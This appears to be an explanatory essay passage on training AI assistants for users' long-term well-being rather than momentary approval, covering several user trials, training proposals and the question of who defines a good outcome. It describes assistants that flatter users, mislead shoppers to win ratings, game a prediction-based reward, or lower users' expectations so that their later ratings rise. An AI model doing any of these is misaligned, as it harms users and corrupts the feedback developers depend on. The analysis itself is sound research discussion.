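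At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

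The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so talking about a problem brought no detectable benefit over talking about a hobby. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group. The difference may therefore reflect the kind of people who follow advice, or who report following it.

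Every participant talked to the model, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Three weeks is a short time in which to judge career advice, since someone who applied for a job the day after the conversation might not have had an interview yet. The researchers' software also replaced potentially harmful messages (about one in 1,100) before participants saw them, which an ordinary chat assistant might not do.

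### Four weeks of daily conversation

The longest of these trials also varied the assistant's behaviour most precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal numbers of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that made it more "relationship-seeking". Adding the direction made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers made five versions, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 adults in the UK, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

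The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with people who had the distant ones. The first five rows are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| **How engaging the model was, first session** | +11 |
| **How engaging the model was, twentieth session** | +4 |
| **How helpful the model was, on average** | +0.2 (could be chance) |
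| **Sadness when conversations ended** | +6 |
| **Intention to seek AI companionship in future** | +6 |
| **Emotional health after four weeks** | 0.00 SD |
| **Social health after four weeks** | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

A developer who compared the two kinds of assistant on the first day would have greatly overestimated people's preference for the friendly one. The friendly assistant's engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while the distant one's rose by 0.19. If both trends continued beyond the trial, the friendly assistant would lose its advantage after about twelve more sessions.

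Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and more so with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to Berridge's account of addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants and estimated that one more person would develop it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a distant one. These are early signs at most. The researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns, so the 23% probably includes people whose feelings barely changed. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

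The finding on emotional health is firmer, with a margin of uncertainty of only 0.05 SD either way, so four weeks with the friendlier assistant almost certainly made little difference on average. Participants who talked about emotional subjects ended the month slightly worse off, by 0.06 SD, than those who talked about politics.

Moderately friendly versions, at about +0.5, were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.3. Developers would have ended up roughly there if they had selected for first impressions, though they could have had other reasons for making models friendlier.

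Asking the same question four weeks later would not have solved the problem, because people still found the friendly assistant more engaging in the twentieth session. A developer would have had to measure something else to discover that the assistant did nothing for their health.

All three groups studied behaviour that approval seems to reward. The direct test would be to train one assistant on immediate ratings and another on later outcomes, then compare how their users fare, but none of these trials did that.

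### Proposals for a longer horizon

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary assistant would remain for coding and similar work. In the new mode, a user would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

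Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's ambiguous messages mean anything. Each time, a comforting answer is reasonable and gets a good rating. Over several weeks, the comfort may keep the person from facing the fact that the other party isn't interested. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train an assistant to notice this, in order of cost:

1. Score single answers for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view.
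2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
3. Compare whole histories of conversations according to how people feel about them later, for example whether they wish they had seen the truth sooner.

The paper argues for these ideas but does not test them. The first would be easy to start with, but it assumes that the chosen behaviours help, and researchers would need long-term data to check that.

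Denton and colleagues also report no trained system. They want developers to consider how assistants affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency over time. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists working with AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction rating would have reflected the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise.

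They also draw a warning from recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. The companies that run these systems found that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run, so they began to optimise for "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether users stayed on the platform, which could make problems such as addiction worse.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) object that most safety research only steers AI away from harm. An assistant could pass every safety test and still do little to improve anyone's life. They want AI systems to actively support flourishing, as users and communities define it. The co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests some interest inside those companies but does not make the proposal company policy. The paper offers a research agenda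 and does not claim a full solution.

The best-tested proposal is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025. They studied an assistant that advises shoppers. If a customer wants a television with a particular feature and the assistant doesn't know whether any model has it, a confident yes will please the customer until the television arrives without the feature. In RLHS, a language model rates the advice only after simulating what happens next, including the purchase and the discovery that the feature is missing. Assistants trained this way misled shoppers less than assistants trained on immediate ratings. In an online study, they also helped real people get what they wanted, and those people were more satisfied.

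RLHS shows that feedback can improve without waiting for real consequences. But a shopper's goal is clear, and a product either has the feature they want or doesn't. To judge advice about a marriage, the simulation would have to predict years of two people's lives and then determine how they ought to feel about those years. If the simulating model predicted that most couples would be happier apart, the assistant would learn from that prediction as though it were real experience.

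In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed basing reward on measurements of the world instead. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback would adjust which measurements count and how much, so the reward would change if the user complained that the programme left them exhausted.

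The essay does not report a test of this scheme on people's well-being. Measurements would prevent some kinds of flattery, because praise doesn't lower a resting heart rate. But the user's satisfaction takes precedence over the measurements, so the scheme has the same problems as approval if the assistant asks about satisfaction too early or can influence it.

### Learning from results that arrive months later

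Suppose a developer wants to know whether frank answers are better for people than soothing ones. Half the users get frank answers and half get soothing ones. After 60 conversations over six months, each user rates their life from 0 to 10. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and frank answers raise the average by 0.1 points, the developer would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standards. Adjusting for how satisfied people were at the start might halve that number. But if 62% of raters prefer soothing answers in the moment, the developer could detect that preference in an afternoon with about 135 comparisons.

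Learning which conversation mattered, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem, is much harder. If the 0.1 points came equally from all 60 conversations, each contributed about 0.0017. Detecting the effect of a single conversation would take 60² times as many people, or about 23 million in each group. A large provider could therefore use life outcomes to compare whole styles of assistant, but hardly to train individual answers.

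The results would also arrive late. Willison notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates by May 2025, about a year after its launch. A developer who waited two years to see how people's career decisions turned out would be learning about an assistant no longer in use.

The prediction model that Anderson and colleagues suggest could provide faster rewards. Suppose it predicts that a user will end up at 5 out of 10, raises its forecast to 6 after the first conversation, and lowers it to 4 after the second. After a third conversation, the user eventually reports 7. Rewarding each of the first two conversations by the change in the forecast, and the last by the report minus the previous forecast, gives +1, −2 and +3. These add up to 2, the final report minus the starting forecast. The assistant can't affect the starting forecast, so the forecasts in between help it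 learn sooner without changing which overall behaviour is best.

That guarantee depends on the final report. If the developer stops collecting reports because they are slow and expensive, the assistant will learn to produce conversations that get high scores from the prediction model. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this technique helps only with assigning credit and somebody still has to specify the long-term goal.

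Following people for months also requires collecting information about their lives. Anderson and colleagues accept that this threatens privacy and would collect as little as possible, only from people who agree. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and the people an assistant has harmed most may be among the least likely to reply.

### Who decides what counts as better

An assistant that gives people what is good for them instead of what they ask for may be paternalistic. The smoker might want practical help with a long-haul flight but get a lecture about his lungs instead. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that someone has authorised to help them act in line with their own higher goals from guidance towards goals that a company sets for them. On that view, a coach may remind the smoker of his plan to quit if he asked for reminders.

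The smoker's consent at the start does not settle what should happen if he later changes his mind. Suppose he switches on the coach on Monday and tries to switch it off on Friday night, when he wants a cigarette. Anderson and colleagues would let him, which puts his momentary preference first. Making him wait a day before the coach switched off would protect the plan he made on Monday, but it would override what he wants on Friday. Developers must choose between the two, as they must when inferring his values from inconsistent choices.

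An optional mode may also reach few of the people who would benefit from it. Few of the smokers in the Philippines signed up for the account that penalised them for failing to quit. Making long-term well-being the default instead makes paternalism a more serious concern. Anderson and colleagues admit that even with an optional mode, companies can steer people through the defaults they set and the names they give each choice.

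People also disagree about what a good outcome is. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave a secure job and open a bakery. An assistant trained to prevent regret might discourage her, because people easily regret a failed business, while one trained to increase her sense of meaning might encourage her. Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale or the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If the bakery left her tired and poor but proud, her score for positive emotion would fall while her score for accomplishment rose, and the developer would need weights to combine them.

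Letting her choose the weights seems better than choosing them for her, since people's priorities differ so much. But her choice would cover only her own interests. Her husband's savings may also be in the bakery, and other people are also harmed when an assistant talks someone out of an apology. Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. If developers published their answers, users and critics would at least have something specific to dispute.

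### When the assistant changes its users' standards

All the proposals that rely on later judgements assume that people will be in a good position to judge, but the assistant may have changed how they judge. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. They also wanted more AI companionship in future. If a developer then asked them what kind of assistant they wanted, their answers would partly reflect the one they had used.

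Regret has the same weakness. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more confident that they were in the right. A man who refused to apologise to his brother after such a conversation might report no regret a year later because the assistant had persuaded him that he had nothing to regret. Training that rewarded low regret would then reinforce the flattery, even though he had lost his relationship with his brother.

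Training an assistant on longer-term ratings can strengthen the incentive to change people's standards. Suppose people rate their lives by how far they exceed their expectations, and a typical user starts at 6. One assistant improves her life enough to raise her rating to 7. Another leaves her life unchanged but gradually lowers her expectations, and her rating rises to 8. Lowering her expectations might take a hundred conversations, so training on single answers would reward it little. Training on her rating after six months would reward it more than the real improvement.

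One safeguard is to ask people what they want before they start using the assistant, and judge the results by those answers. This would catch the case of the man who originally hoped to stay close to his brother. But it would also penalise an assistant that helped someone outgrow a bad goal, such as impressing a cruel father.

Developers could also collect evidence that is harder for the assistant to influence, for instance by asking the brother, with both men's permission, or by measuring savings and sleep. Or they could ask a random group of users to stop using the assistant for a month and then judge its past advice. If this group thought less of the advice than users who continued, the continuing users' approval would probably depend on the assistant's influence, and developers should not train on it.
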